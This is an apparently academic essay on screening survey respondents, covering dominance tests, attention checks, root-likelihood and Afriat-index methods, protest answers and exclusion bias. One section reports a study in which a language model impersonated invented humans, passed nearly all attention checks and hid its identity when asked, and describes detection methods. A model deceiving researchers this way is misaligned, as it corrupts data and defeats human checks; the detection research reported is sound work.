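In a time trade-off, researchers compare pairs of illnesses in which one is at least as bad in every respect and worse in at least one. A respondent who gives the worse illness the higher value has made an ordering error. These errors are easy to make when the illnesses are similar. Suppose a woman's true values for two illnesses are 0.70 and 0.65, and her answers miss the true values by random amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will put the illnesses in the wrong order 36% of the time. Given five separate pairs like this, she has an 89% chance of reversing at least one. If the values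 were 0.70 and 0.40, she would have less than a 2% chance of reversing a pair. This helps explain how a rule against ordering errors could remove up to half of a sample, as Attema and colleagues reported.

Attention checks don't depend on what anyone prefers. A typical check is an instruction to select "disagree" for the third item in a list, and nobody has a considered reason to do otherwise. Of all the tests, these come closest to the purely procedural standard described in the previous section. But a check only shows whether the respondent was reading at that moment, and someone who reads every line can still misunderstand a ten-year trade-off.

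Completion time is also a measure of how people answered, but a crude one. Some people may finish fast because they read quickly or already know what they think, and a slow respondent may be doing something else. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded what participants did while filling in an online survey and found that they often browsed other websites.

Researchers don't agree on what a failed test shows. Among the 28 studies with a dominance test, the stated reason for including it was concern about understanding in eight, concern about attention in four, and a wish to test rationality in three. Some researchers called the same kind of question a logic test, and others called it a control measure. The confusion isn't limited to dominance tests. Pearce, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, reviewed 75 health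 studies that considered whether participants had understood. Most of the methods they found measure one sign of understanding, such as consistency, rather than whether the person grasped both the subject and the task. Of the 18 studies that relied on trying out the questionnaire in advance, seven didn't report what the researchers learned from it.

### How many failures should a researcher expect?

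Tervonen and colleagues wrote to the research teams behind all 28 studies and received data from 14 of them. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 21%, and only one was above 10%. Researchers excluded participants because of the dominance test in 13 of the 28 studies. Ten studies compared their results with and without the people who had failed, and the model was not sensitive to the difference in any of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, according to the review's table, only two of those ten were among the 13 that excluded people, and in another nobody had failed.

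The review's central argument is that the researchers' own model predicts failures. Under the logit formula, random error sometimes leads people to choose an option they value less, and for a dominated option the probability is:

P(fail) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap))

The gap is the difference in value between the better option and the worse one. With a gap of 3, the formula gives a failure rate of about 5%. With a gap of 1, it gives about 27%, even if everyone in the sample understands the question and wants what the researcher expects.

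The gap depends on how the researcher writes the test. Under the weights that Tinelli and colleagues estimated for skin-cancer treatments, the gap between a free treatment and an otherwise identical one priced at £300 is 300 × 0.0031 = 0.93, and the model predicts that 28% of patients will choose to pay. If the £300 version also has a 70% chance of clearance instead of 90%, severe side effects instead of mild ones, and a severe change in appearance instead of none, the gap rises to 5.51 and the predicted failure rate drops to 0.4%. Both questions are dominance tests, but excluding everyone who fails could remove more than a quarter of the sample with the first and almost nobody with the second.

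Tervonen and colleagues describe two ways a respondent who is reasoning well could still produce the random error. She could make an ordinary slip, or she could know or assume something the survey left out. For example, a patient who infers that a more expensive clinic gives better care is choosing sensibly between the clinics as she imagines them.

They then compared predicted and observed failure rates for 14 tests. Fewer people failed than the model predicted in seven tests, the two rates did not differ significantly in five, and significantly more people failed than predicted in only two. The 21% failure rate in the study of patients' views on nurses who prescribe medicines arose because neither option in its test was truly dominant, and the model predicted a rate of 20.5%. In a study of injected diabetes drugs, the model predicted that 26% of people would fail and only 4% did, but the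 researchers still excluded those who failed.

A weakness of this comparison is that the standard logit formula assumes the random error is equally large in every question, but people probably make fewer errors when one option is better in every respect. Bliemer and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly (1994) whose first question had a dominant option. When Bradley and Daly let the size of the error vary between questions, it was much smaller in the first question. If this is typical, the formula predicts too many failures, so finding fewer than it predicts is not very reassuring. The 4% who failed in the diabetes study could all have been guessing, and if so, about another 4% guessed and passed.

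Inattentive respondents also raise the predicted failure rate, because their random answers pull the estimated weights towards zero and shrink the gap. In an extreme case, a survey about genetic testing before epilepsy treatment, the weights were so uncertain that the predicted rate was 49%, while only 6% of respondents failed. Tervonen and colleagues recognise this problem. They recommend using the comparison to check how well researchers designed a study, and they reject using the test as a simple pass or fail for individuals.

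### Whom does a dominance test remove?

Suppose that 1,000 people take a survey. A hundred answer at random, and 900 pay attention but slip on 3% of questions. The researcher includes one dominance test with two options and excludes everyone who fails it:

| | Excluded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at random | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Paid attention | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 77 | 923 | 1,000 |

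The test excludes 50% of random respondents (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of attentive ones (its specificity). Attentive people still make up 35% of those excluded, because they far outnumber random respondents. The test cuts the share of random respondents from 10% to about 5.4%. If only 20 of the 1,000 had answered at random, the test would have excluded ten of them and 29 attentive people, so three quarters of the exclusions would have been mistakes.

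Adding tests reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the researcher uses three tests and excludes anyone who fails at least one, she removes about 88 of the 100 random respondents but also 79 attentive ones. If she uses two and excludes only those who fail both, she removes about one attentive respondent but keeps 75 of the random ones. A test with three options, two of them dominated, catches two thirds of the people who guess, because only one third pick the undominated option by chance.

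The example assumes that careless people choose at random, but many don't. Someone who always ticks the left-hand box gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, and will pass a dominance test if the better option is on the left. The 3% slip rate also depends partly on how the researcher designs the survey. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, changed a survey so that the options in each question shared some levels, leaving fewer differences to compare. Choices became 30% more consistent, and adding colour to mark the levels raised the improvement to more than 60%. A respondent who fails a test in a cluttered table might therefore have passed it in a clearer one.

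Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, measured these errors in real surveys. They found that dominance and repeated choice were the most common tests in recent health, marketing, transport and environmental research, then put both into four new surveys. How well the tests performed depended on the kind of bad answering to be detected, the number of options per question and the number of tests. They concluded that both tests are unreliable for screening and reduce statistical power. Nearly everyone picks the dominant option, so a dominance question reveals little about how people trade one attribute against another and takes the place of a more useful question.

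### The root-likelihood test

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas prefer a test from marketing research that needs no extra questions. The analyst fits a choice model to the survey, then looks up the probability that the model gave to each choice a respondent actually made. The person's root likelihood is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For T questions:

RLH = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T)^(1/T)

The root likelihood approaches 1 if the model predicted every choice with near certainty, and is 0.5 if the model did no better than a coin toss on questions with two options. An analyst can simulate people who answer at random, see how high they usually score, and exclude real respondents who score no higher. Dominance and repeated-choice tests did considerably worse than this method in all but one of the scenarios that Jonker, Roudijk and Maas examined. The comparison may favor the root likelihood somewhat,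 because the benchmark for judging the tests was also a fitted choice model. Still, it makes sense that the root likelihood would outperform a test based on one or two answers, because it uses every answer a person gives.

The test can also penalise unusual preferences, depending on whose weights the model uses. Suppose an analyst uses the average weights of the whole sample, and these give the popular option an 80% chance of being chosen on each of ten questions. A respondent who always picks the popular option scores 0.8. A coin-tosser who picks it five times scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A third respondent, whose preferences are the opposite of most people's, picks the unpopular option all ten times and scores 0.2. The test therefore ranks her below the coin-tosser, even though her choices are perfectly consistent.

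Jonker, Roudijk and Maas summarised preferences with a mixed logit model, which lets the weights differ between people. An analyst can then estimate the third respondent's own weights, partly from her answers and partly from the spread of weights in the sample. If her answers count for enough, the estimate will reflect her preferences and she too can score about 0.8. But she makes only a limited number of choices, so if few others share her tastes, her estimated weights will be pulled towards the average. Her score is therefore probably still too low, though by much less. The analyst could avoid this by fitting each person's weights freely to their own answers. But with only ten or so choices per person, the weights would also fit chance patterns in the coin-tosser's answers, which would raise his score.

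The root likelihood therefore measures how predictable a person is. Someone who always picks the cheapest option to finish the survey quickly is very predictable. So is a non-trader who always chooses the longer life, and both can score well. A patient who considers every question carefully but finds the options almost equally good will score near 0.5, the same as someone who answers by tossing a coin.

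### Testing choices against a budget

Economists can test a respondent's consistency without comparing them with other people. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran such a test on 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel and looked at which groups scored low. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. For each decision, the computer set an exchange rate between the accounts and drew a line on the screen showing all the possible divisions. At the end, it picked one decision and then one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the person received €0.25 for every point in that account.

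Suppose that in the first decision a woman can have up to 100 points in the blue account or up to 50 in the red one, so she gives up two blue points for each red point. She chooses 20 blue and 40 red, which uses her whole budget of 100 (20 + 2 × 40). Choosing 40 blue and 20 red would have used only 80, leaving room for more points. In the second decision the rates are reversed, so she can have up to 50 blue or 100 red. She now chooses 40 blue and 20 red, which again uses the whole budget, while 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 80.

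| | Spends 100 on | Could have had, for 80 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 20 blue, 40 red | 40 blue, 20 red |
| Second decision | 40 blue, 20 red | 20 blue, 40 red |

If she prefers more points to fewer, her first choice implies that she strictly prefers 20 blue and 40 red to the other division, and her second choice implies the reverse. No stable ranking could produce both choices. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out this pattern, along with longer cycles across many decisions. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices like these satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function could have produced them all.

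One small slip is enough to violate the axiom, so Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the violations are. The analyst shrinks every budget by the same percentage until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the fraction that remains. For this woman it is 0.80, because once the budgets shrink by a fifth, neither division she rejected costs less than the budget she had when she rejected it. If she had chosen 34 blue and 32 red the second time, shrinking the budgets by about 2% would have removed the contradiction, and her index would have been about 0.98.

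The average score in the Dutch sample was 0.881, so a typical person's budgets had to shrink by about 12%. Choi and colleagues found that average scores were 5.1 percentage points lower for people over a certain age, 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes, 2.6 points lower for people with less education and 2.4 points lower for women. After accounting for income, education and other characteristics, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the household's finances was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the index reflects a general ability to make good decisions. That seems plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. A researcher who used the index to exclude people would exclude a larger share of the old and the poor.

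Careful people can get low scores too. Choi and colleagues say low scores may come from slips of the hand, simple rules of thumb, or preferences that depend on something the experimenter can't see. If the first budget leads a person to treat 40 red points as a benchmark, and the second changes that benchmark, the person may want a different division each time without having misunderstood anything.

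A perfect score doesn't prove much either. Anyone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect 1. This is consistent but foolish, because the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and she should never put more points in the one with the worse exchange rate. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts swapped, and computed the index again. The average fell to 0.733. The second index is arguably the better measure of whether people handled this task well, but it measures more than coherence, because it depends on the assumption that nobody has a reason to favour blue.

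The original index already assumes that more points are better than fewer. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, explains why Afriat's test needs an assumption of this kind. Without it, someone who didn't care about the outcome could have made any set of choices, so no choices would count as inconsistent. "More is better" makes sense for money but not for opinions, since a person may want moderate spending on defence. Seror instead assumes that each respondent has their own ideal answer and prefers to be closer to it. He asked 469 French people two questions about policy priorities 19 times, under constraints that forced them to give up agreement on one question to express it on the other. On average, a single ideal answer could explain 82% of a person's choices.

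### What does an attention check prove now?

All these tests were designed to catch careless or confused people, who tend to contradict themselves. Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that a computer program can now fill in a survey without contradicting itself. His program used o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, to answer as an invented person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Its answers were also consistent with each other. The rent it reported rose with its invented income, and when it played someone over 65, it reported having children but spending no time at their sporting events.

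Passing an attention check used to be fairly good evidence that the respondent was an attentive person, but now it shows only that the respondent, human or program, could follow an instruction. Failing one has become a modest sign that the respondent is human, so excluding respondents who fail can raise the share of programs in the sample. If 100 such programs were added to the survey of 1,000 people above and never failed the dominance test, the test would exclude 77 people and no programs, and the programs' share would rise from 9.1% to 9.8%. The increase is small, but the screening was meant to improve the data, and each further test of coherence would raise the share again.

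Researchers dispute how often this happens in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases: a person who uses a language model to help with some answers, a program that completes a survey once someone gives it the link, and a program that joins a survey company's panel by itself and keeps up a false identity for months. They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second and that the third would be much harder, because good panels track members' devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that he withheld his code, so nobody can check his results. The distinction is useful, though the five have an interest in the answer, since one works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

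In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran surveys with 250 people on two recruitment platforms. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific, and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had used a language model for at least one written answer. They found no programs completing the survey alone, though such tools were not yet widely available. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study that looked for answers no human had written. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood pointed out that outside researchers can't inspect the tool.

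Even the flagged responses may not have come from language models. They showed poor comprehension and little consistency, whereas the chatbots the researchers tested for comparison did better than humans on nearly every measure. The lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks the flagged responses came from the simple scripts that have caused problems for online surveys for years. Human respondents can also look like bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes people abroad who speak little English and answer surveys for the money. Traditional tests should still catch many of them.

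To detect language models, researchers are moving from checking what respondents answer to checking how they answer. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing software easily detects chatbot text when someone just pastes in a question, but does little better than chance when the model plays a complete invented person. The invented people still behaved differently from real ones across a survey. Combining several of these differences improved detection, although targeted instructions to the model can hide any one of them. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. They also recommend attention checks that need a written reply, because language models tend to answer even simple checks of this kind in a distinctive way.

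These methods don't penalise anyone for an unexpected preference, but they can still exclude the wrong people. Copying and pasting was the most useful sign that Xu and Malkin found, but they acknowledge that it can't show whether a model invented an answer or tidied up one the respondent had already written. A researcher who removes everyone who pasted text will lose some people who had their own view and wanted help with the grammar.

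## Do people who fail the tests reason badly?

Many people who fail the tests don't reason badly, as Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argued in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*. Health researchers had been removing respondents who failed tests of monotonicity, usually dominance tests. They had also been removing respondents with lexicographic preferences, who ranked the attributes and decided on the most important one alone unless the options tied on it. Lancsar and Louviere claim that an answer can look irrational for reasons unrelated to how well the person thought, so deleting it may remove a valid preference. They don't claim that every answer is rational.

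### Answers to a different question

Respondents may fill in what the survey leaves out. For example, they may take a higher price as a sign of quality, like the patient choosing between clinics. *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Rezaei and Patterson, 2015) attributes this explanation, among others, to Lancsar and Louviere.

In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) asked respondents to think aloud while choosing between screening tests for bowel cancer, then compared what people said with the results of the usual rationality tests. Some people who failed the rationality tests had given sensible reasons for their choices. One respondent, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), believed that "if you pay more you are obviously going to get more".

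A small assumption is enough to justify paying more. Based on the weights from the skin-cancer study, £300 mattered as much to the average patient as 8.5 percentage points of clearance (0.93 / 0.109). Suppose she sees two treatments that differ only in price and assumes that the £300 one comes with a better surgeon. If she values a better surgeon more than those 8.5 points, she should choose the £300 treatment, even though that choice fails the dominance test.

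Her answer is still misleading, because the researcher wanted to know about the treatment in the table and she valued a different one. If many people do the same, the estimated weight on cost will combine their dislike of paying with their beliefs about quality. Sound reasoning therefore doesn't make an answer usable unless the researcher also finds out what the respondent assumed.

Another respondent in the same study was unemployed, couldn't afford £48, and said that cost "was coming out of the equation" as the questions went on. Healthcare Economist explains that some people could afford neither option and so ignored both prices. Ignoring price is a reasonable way to choose a preferred test, but it would put this person's weight on cost close to zero. Dividing by that weight to estimate willingness to pay would make someone too poor to pay £48 appear willing to pay almost anything.

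*'Irrational' stated preferences* (San Miguel, Ryan and Amaya‐Amaya, 2005) combined rationality tests with qualitative evidence. Most respondents passed, and a significant proportion of those who failed seemed to have reformulated the experiment in their own minds and answered a different question. People who do the task well also reinterpret it. In *Deciding Between SF-6Dv2 Health States*, 40 people thought aloud while comparing descriptions of ill health. All of them traded one aspect of health against another, as the method requires, but one of their three main strategies was to reinterpret the descriptions.

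### Faults in the survey, and preferences that look like shortcuts

Some respondents fail because the experiment is badly designed. Louviere and Lancsar, in *Choice experiments in health*, judged that few health choice experiments had so far been "best practice". One easy mistake is to assume that everyone wants more of an attribute, or that everyone wants less.

Mortimer and Segal (2008), in *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, asked Australians which of two life-saving programmes the government should fund. The programmes differed in features such as the lives saved, the cost, and the share of the cost that patients would pay. Respondents also wrote brief reasons for their choices, which Mortimer and Segal classified for a subsample of just over 100 people. Reasons in favour of a higher patient contribution came up 54 times, and reasons in favour of a lower one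 35 times. One person thought that patients don't stick with things they get for free, while another worried that charges would keep young adults away. Either could have failed a dominance test for a good reason, the first if the test treated lower charges as better and the second if it treated higher charges as better.

Lexicographic choices are harder to interpret. Someone who picks the cheapest option every time may be saving effort, or may care about price more than anything else. Ryan and colleagues found that people who seemed unwilling to trade one attribute for another rated particular attributes very highly and were not trying to simplify the task.

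According to Rezaei and Patterson, Lancsar and Louviere also hold that such preferences don't contradict rationality and that researchers can still represent them with a utility function. The continuity axiom excludes absolute priorities, but a utility function that satisfies it can still produce the same survey choices, because a survey offers only a few levels of each attribute. Suppose that the clearance rates in a survey are at least 10 percentage points apart, that each point is worth 1 unit of value to a particular patient, and that differences in scarring, side effects and cost can never add up to more than 5 units for her. Any difference in clearance is then worth at least 10 units, so the other attributes can't outweigh it. She will make the same choices as someone who gives clearance absolute priority, so the researcher can't tell the two apart.

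Lancsar and Louviere's defence extends to people who break the standard theory in other ways, because an answer that is irrational under one theory of choice may be rational under another. Rezaei and Patterson mention the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when the other options make it the middle one. This is a mistake if each option has a fixed value, but not if its value depends on what else is available, as in theories where people try to avoid regretting the option they turned down. The defence is reasonable when researchers have independent evidence for the alternative theory, but if they can choose a theory after seeing the answers, they can excuse almost any answer.

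### Learning during the survey

People who have never thought about screening tests may work out what they want as they answer, so their early answers can conflict with their later ones even though they took care over both.

Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal (2006), in *Testing preference axioms in discrete choice experiments*, examine how Mandy Ryan and Fernando San Miguel tried to separate learning from other causes of changed answers. Respondents answered one question twice, then a second question twice. Ryan and San Miguel attributed a reversal on only the first question to learning, and a reversal on only the second to random error or tiredness. They took reversals on both as a sign of incomplete preferences, and no reversals as a sign of complete ones.

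Hougaard and colleagues object that a single repetition can't distinguish learning from error. The skin-cancer patient whose repeated answers would differ 44% of the time shows why. Suppose that both questions are equally close for her, and that her preferences never change:

| Reversal on first question | Reversal on second question | Label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Complete preferences | 31% |
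| Yes | No | Learning | 25% |
| No | Yes | Random error or tiredness | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | Incomplete preferences | 19% |

She could get any of the four labels by chance. More repetitions would help detect learning, because her answers would become more consistent if she were learning. But Hougaard and colleagues, like Ghafouri and colleagues, argue that we can't tell from choices alone whether someone has no preference or a weak one.

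### Evidence of real mistakes

Mortimer and Segal's survey also contains some of the clearest evidence on the other side. It included one dominance test, and 8 of the 274 respondents chose the worse programme. One picked the more expensive programme and gave "costs less" as the reason. Another picked the less effective one, saying it "saves more lives for equal cost to government". Both seem to have known what they wanted but ticked the wrong box or misread which programme was which.

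Mortimer and Segal described the eight as careless rather than irrational. Most had given detailed explanations of their reasoning that could not be called irrational. Mortimer and Segal kept all eight because there were so few and random lapses were unlikely to bias the results. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* also kept people who failed, who made up 3% to 8% of each group of students, but on the grounds that their answers might reflect legitimate ways of deciding.

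The low failure rate in Australia may not apply elsewhere. Mortimer and Segal posted their questionnaire to 4,000 addresses and got answers from fewer than 7%. People who volunteer to fill in a long postal survey are probably more careful than people who answer online surveys for money.

The written reasons are also limited as evidence because people wrote them after choosing. Someone who ticked a box at random might have written "costs less" because they had to give a reason and this was an obvious one. Even a reason that fits the choice could have been made up afterwards, since anyone who picked the more expensive test can say that price is a sign of quality, even if they hadn't thought of it before someone asked.

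Thinking aloud partly solves this problem, because people talk while they are deciding. But they do so in front of an interviewer, which probably makes them more careful. The interviews in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* lasted 38 minutes on average, and few people will answer at random while explaining each answer. The method is therefore better for finding sensible reasons for odd answers than for finding carelessness, and we can't tell from the interview studies what share of failures in an ordinary survey had a good reason behind them.

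San Miguel and colleagues found that task complexity affected whether people passed. A firm belief that expensive tests are better shouldn't depend much on how complicated the survey is, so some of the failures probably came from difficulty with the task.

Rezaei and Patterson looked for contradictions between a person's answers to different questions. For example, a traveller might accept a journey that is one step better on time and two steps worse on comfort, then reject a better deal that is two steps better on time and only one step worse on comfort. Rezaei and Patterson found that such contradictions were common in three experiments, and more common in the more complex ones. A random utility model predicts some of these contradictions, as it predicts some failed dominance tests, but the effect of complexity again suggests that people were struggling.

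Rezaei and Patterson also found that their models fitted the data significantly better after they excluded the inconsistent answers. This is weaker evidence, because removing the answers that a model predicts worst usually improves its fit, whether those answers were careless or merely unusual. Hess, Rose and Polak (2008) examined four travel datasets and criticised the usual ways of identifying inconsistent, lexicographic and non-trading respondents as rather ad hoc.

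### Errors that follow the interviewer

Interviewers can also affect whether a respondent looks inconsistent. In *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017) analysed interviews with 1,296 people in five Chinese cities, each of whom valued ten health states. The 20 interviewers were students and researchers who had attended a one-day workshop and done some practice interviews.

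Of the respondents, 723 never valued a worse state above a better one, 499 were slightly inconsistent and 74 were severely inconsistent. Respondents counted as severely inconsistent if they reversed more than 10% of the pairs that had a logical order, by an average of more than 0.2 in value, and the states in those pairs differed substantially.

Yang and colleagues compared each interviewer with the one whose respondents showed a middling level of inconsistency. Interviewer 7 stood out, with respondents whose risk of severe inconsistency relative to none was about 7 times as high and whose risk of slight inconsistency was about 3.5 times as high. The first figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 28) because so few people were severely inconsistent.

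Interviewers also improved with practice. They conducted about 65 interviews each on average, and their later interviews produced fewer inconsistencies of both kinds. Respondents were less likely to be slightly inconsistent if they spent longer on the practice example, which asked them to imagine living in a wheelchair, but more likely if they spent longer on the ten real questions, perhaps because confused respondents took longer to answer.

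Among these respondents, men had more than twice the relative risk of severe inconsistency, but neither age nor education made a significant difference. Earlier studies in other countries had found more inconsistency among older and less educated people, while a previous Chinese study found more among the young and well educated. If inconsistency mainly reflected a lack of ability, the same groups should do badly in every study.

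The study was not an experiment on interviewers, who worked in different cities and recruited people in places such as parks and shopping centres, so Interviewer 7 may have met people who would have struggled with any interviewer. Differences between respondents are a less convincing explanation for the effect of practice, which was measured by comparing each interviewer's earlier work with their later work. At least some inconsistent respondents would probably have been consistent if the same interviewer had reached them a few weeks later, so a rule against inconsistency would have excluded them because of the interviewer's inexperience. Yang and colleagues conclude that a study meant to represent the public can't remove the people most prone to inconsistency, and that interviewers should give them more attention.

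However, giving respondents more practice may also bias their answers. *Guidance or Misdirection?* reviews evidence that practice questions in discrete choice experiments can change what people appear to want. Questions meant to teach people to make trade-offs can anchor them on the first levels they see, which shifts estimates of what they would pay. If the same happens in a time trade-off, a longer practice example could make answers more consistent partly by giving everyone the same starting point.

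### Refusing to give up any life

Non-traders give consistent answers, but one reason to exclude them is the suspicion that they refuse to trade to get through the task with less effort. In some time trade-offs, the interviewer starts with ten healthy years and takes off one unit at a time until the respondent refuses to go lower. Someone who refuses at the first step finishes soonest, and Attema and colleagues note that respondents may realise this and answer strategically. Other versions ask everyone the same number of questions, so refusing saves no time and there is less reason to suspect non-traders.

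A better argument for exclusion applies even to people who have thought hard. A woman who believes it is wrong to bargain away any of her life will give up none of it to avoid either a mild skin rash or constant pain, so the method assigns both a value of 1. She may think that constant pain is terrible, but her answers don't measure how bad she thinks it is, and counting them as a 1 attributes to her a view that she doesn't hold.

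The case against excluding her is that her refusal expresses what she wants. A treatment that relieves her pain but shortens her life would make her worse off by her own standards, and a health service that ignored people like her would overestimate how much the public wants such treatments. Some apparent non-traders would also give up a little time. If the survey uses half-year steps, a man who would give up three months out of ten years may have to answer "none". The survey then records his value as 1 instead of 0.975, and such a small error is a poor reason to exclude him.

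Researchers can also check whether a non-trader has understood the task. Many time trade-offs begin by asking whether the respondent would prefer ten years with the illness or ten years in full health. Someone who chooses the ten years of illness has probably misunderstood. A non-trader who chooses the healthy years has shown that she wants to be healthy but won't shorten her life for it. Researchers have little reason to exclude her for bad reasoning, though they shouldn't interpret her score of 1 as a claim that the illness is harmless.

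### Refusing to pay for nature

Environmental economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or a species. Some people refuse because they object to paying or to the question, and not because they place no value on the thing itself. Economists call these protest responses. They usually ask people who refuse for their reasons, then keep some of the refusals as genuine values of zero and exclude the rest. Suppose that a survey asks households to pay an extra £20 a year in local tax to restore a marsh:

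| Reason for refusing | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| "I can't afford it" | Keep as zero |
| "The marsh isn't worth £20 to me" | Keep as zero |
| "The company that drained it should pay" | Exclude as a protest |
| "The council would waste the money" | Exclude as a protest |
| "You can't put a price on nature" | Exclude as a protest |

The argument for excluding the last three is that none of them said the marsh is worthless. The woman who blames the company may care about the marsh more than anyone else in the survey, and counting her as a zero would make the public seem more indifferent than it is.

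Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the survey is for. If it is meant to estimate how much people value the marsh, her zero is misleading. But if the council wants to know whether residents would support the tax, her objection is relevant, and excluding her would exaggerate support for the plan. The man who doesn't trust the council may also be making a reasonable prediction. If he thinks the council has only a one in four chance of restoring the marsh, he could value a restored marsh at £60 and still have good reason to refuse to pay £20, since that chance is worth about £15 to him.

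Views about who should pay don't always count as protests. One of Mortimer and Segal's respondents wrote that patients should pay for the programme if their behaviour had partly caused the health problem. Mortimer and Segal treated this as an ordinary reason for a choice, because the patients' share of the cost was one of the attributes in their survey. The woman who wants the company to pay for the marsh holds much the same principle. She counts as a protester only because her survey has no option in which the company pays.

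The person who refuses to put a price on nature is more like a non-trader in a time trade-off. No amount of money describes her view, so any figure the researcher enters for her will be wrong. Leaving her out of an average in pounds is defensible, as long as the researcher presents the result as the average among people willing to make the trade. But the researcher has no good grounds for saying that she reasoned badly, since she understood the question and rejected its premise.

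Asking for reasons only from people who refuse to pay also makes the screening one-sided. A man who agrees to pay £20 to protect a marsh because he wants to show support for conservation, and who would have agreed just as readily to £5 or £50, hasn't weighed the marsh against the money either. The researcher will keep his answer but exclude people who refused without weighing the two.

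## What happens to the result when they are excluded?

If the people who fail a test would have answered the main question much like everyone else, excluding them makes the sample smaller but changes the result little. That may be common, since Tervonen and colleagues' review found ten health studies that checked whether exclusion made a difference, and it made none in any of them. But people with one opinion may fail more often than people with another, and then exclusion shifts the result. If holding an opinion itself counts as failing, exclusion removes everyone who holds it, so the researcher could know the result before asking anyone.

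### When one side fails more often

Mortimer and Segal's respondents disagreed about whether patients should pay part of the cost of a health programme. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a survey on this question, with 500 against charges and 500 in favour. The survey includes a dominance test with two programmes that differ only in what patients pay, and the researcher treats the lower charge as better. In this example, 90% of the people against charges pass the test, but only 30% of those in favour do, because most of them choose the higher charge, which they prefer.

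| | Before the test | After the test | Share of those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: against charges | 500 | 450 | 75% |
| B: in favour of charges | 500 | 150 | 25% |

The researcher will report that 75% of people oppose charges, when the true figure is 50%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error. With 600 people left after the exclusions, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. With 60,000, it would be about 0.35 points, but the estimate would still be 75%.

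Excluding those who fail multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of A's pass rate to B's. Here the odds become 1 × (90/30), or three to one. A researcher who knew both pass rates could divide by three and recover the even split. An even split among those who remain would mean that the full sample favoured charges by three to one. Usually, though, the researcher knows only that 60% of people passed overall. That figure would be the same if 60% of each side had passed, and the reported result would then be correct.

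Choi and colleagues found lower consistency scores among older and poorer people. Excluding people who fail a consistency test could therefore shift the result on any question where those groups think differently from others, even if their opinions didn't cause them to fail.

### When the opinion is the reason for exclusion

Suppose the researcher excludes everyone who favours charges, on the grounds that no sensible person would want patients to pay more. Everyone who remains opposes charges, and this would be true even if nine in ten members of the public favoured them.

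Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Someone who thought the first claim twice as likely as the second would multiply those odds of two by the ratio. The remaining respondents were bound to agree with each other under either claim about the public, so the likelihood ratio of their unanimity is 1/1 = 1, and nobody should change their mind because of it.

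The dominance test in the first example did less damage. If the public were evenly split, about 75% of the people who passed would oppose charges. If 80% of the public opposed them, the figure would be about 92%. A reader who knew the pass rates could therefore treat a survey result of 92% as strong evidence that 80% of the public opposed charges, rather than half.

Even in the circular case, the number of exclusions is informative. If the researcher reports removing 500 of 1,000 people because they favoured charges, a reader can work out how opinion was divided. The evidence is lost only if the researcher leaves the number out, or reports that 500 people failed a rationality test without saying what counted as failing.

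### How far could the excluded people move the result?

A reader who knows how many people the researcher excluded can work out how wrong the result might be, even without knowing anything else about those people. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski (1995) derived limits on this kind of error for partly unreliable data in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people fail a test and are excluded, and 480 of the other 800 choose A. The researcher reports a share of 60%. The share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 48% (480/1,000), if none of the 200 really prefer A, to 68% (680/1,000), if all of them do.

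More generally, if the researcher excludes a fraction e of the sample and a share s of the rest choose A:

lowest possible share = (1 − e) × s

highest possible share = (1 − e) × s + e

The gap between the two always equals e, the fraction excluded. It doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so it is a separate uncertainty from the usual margin of error. In this example it is wide enough that A may not have a majority.

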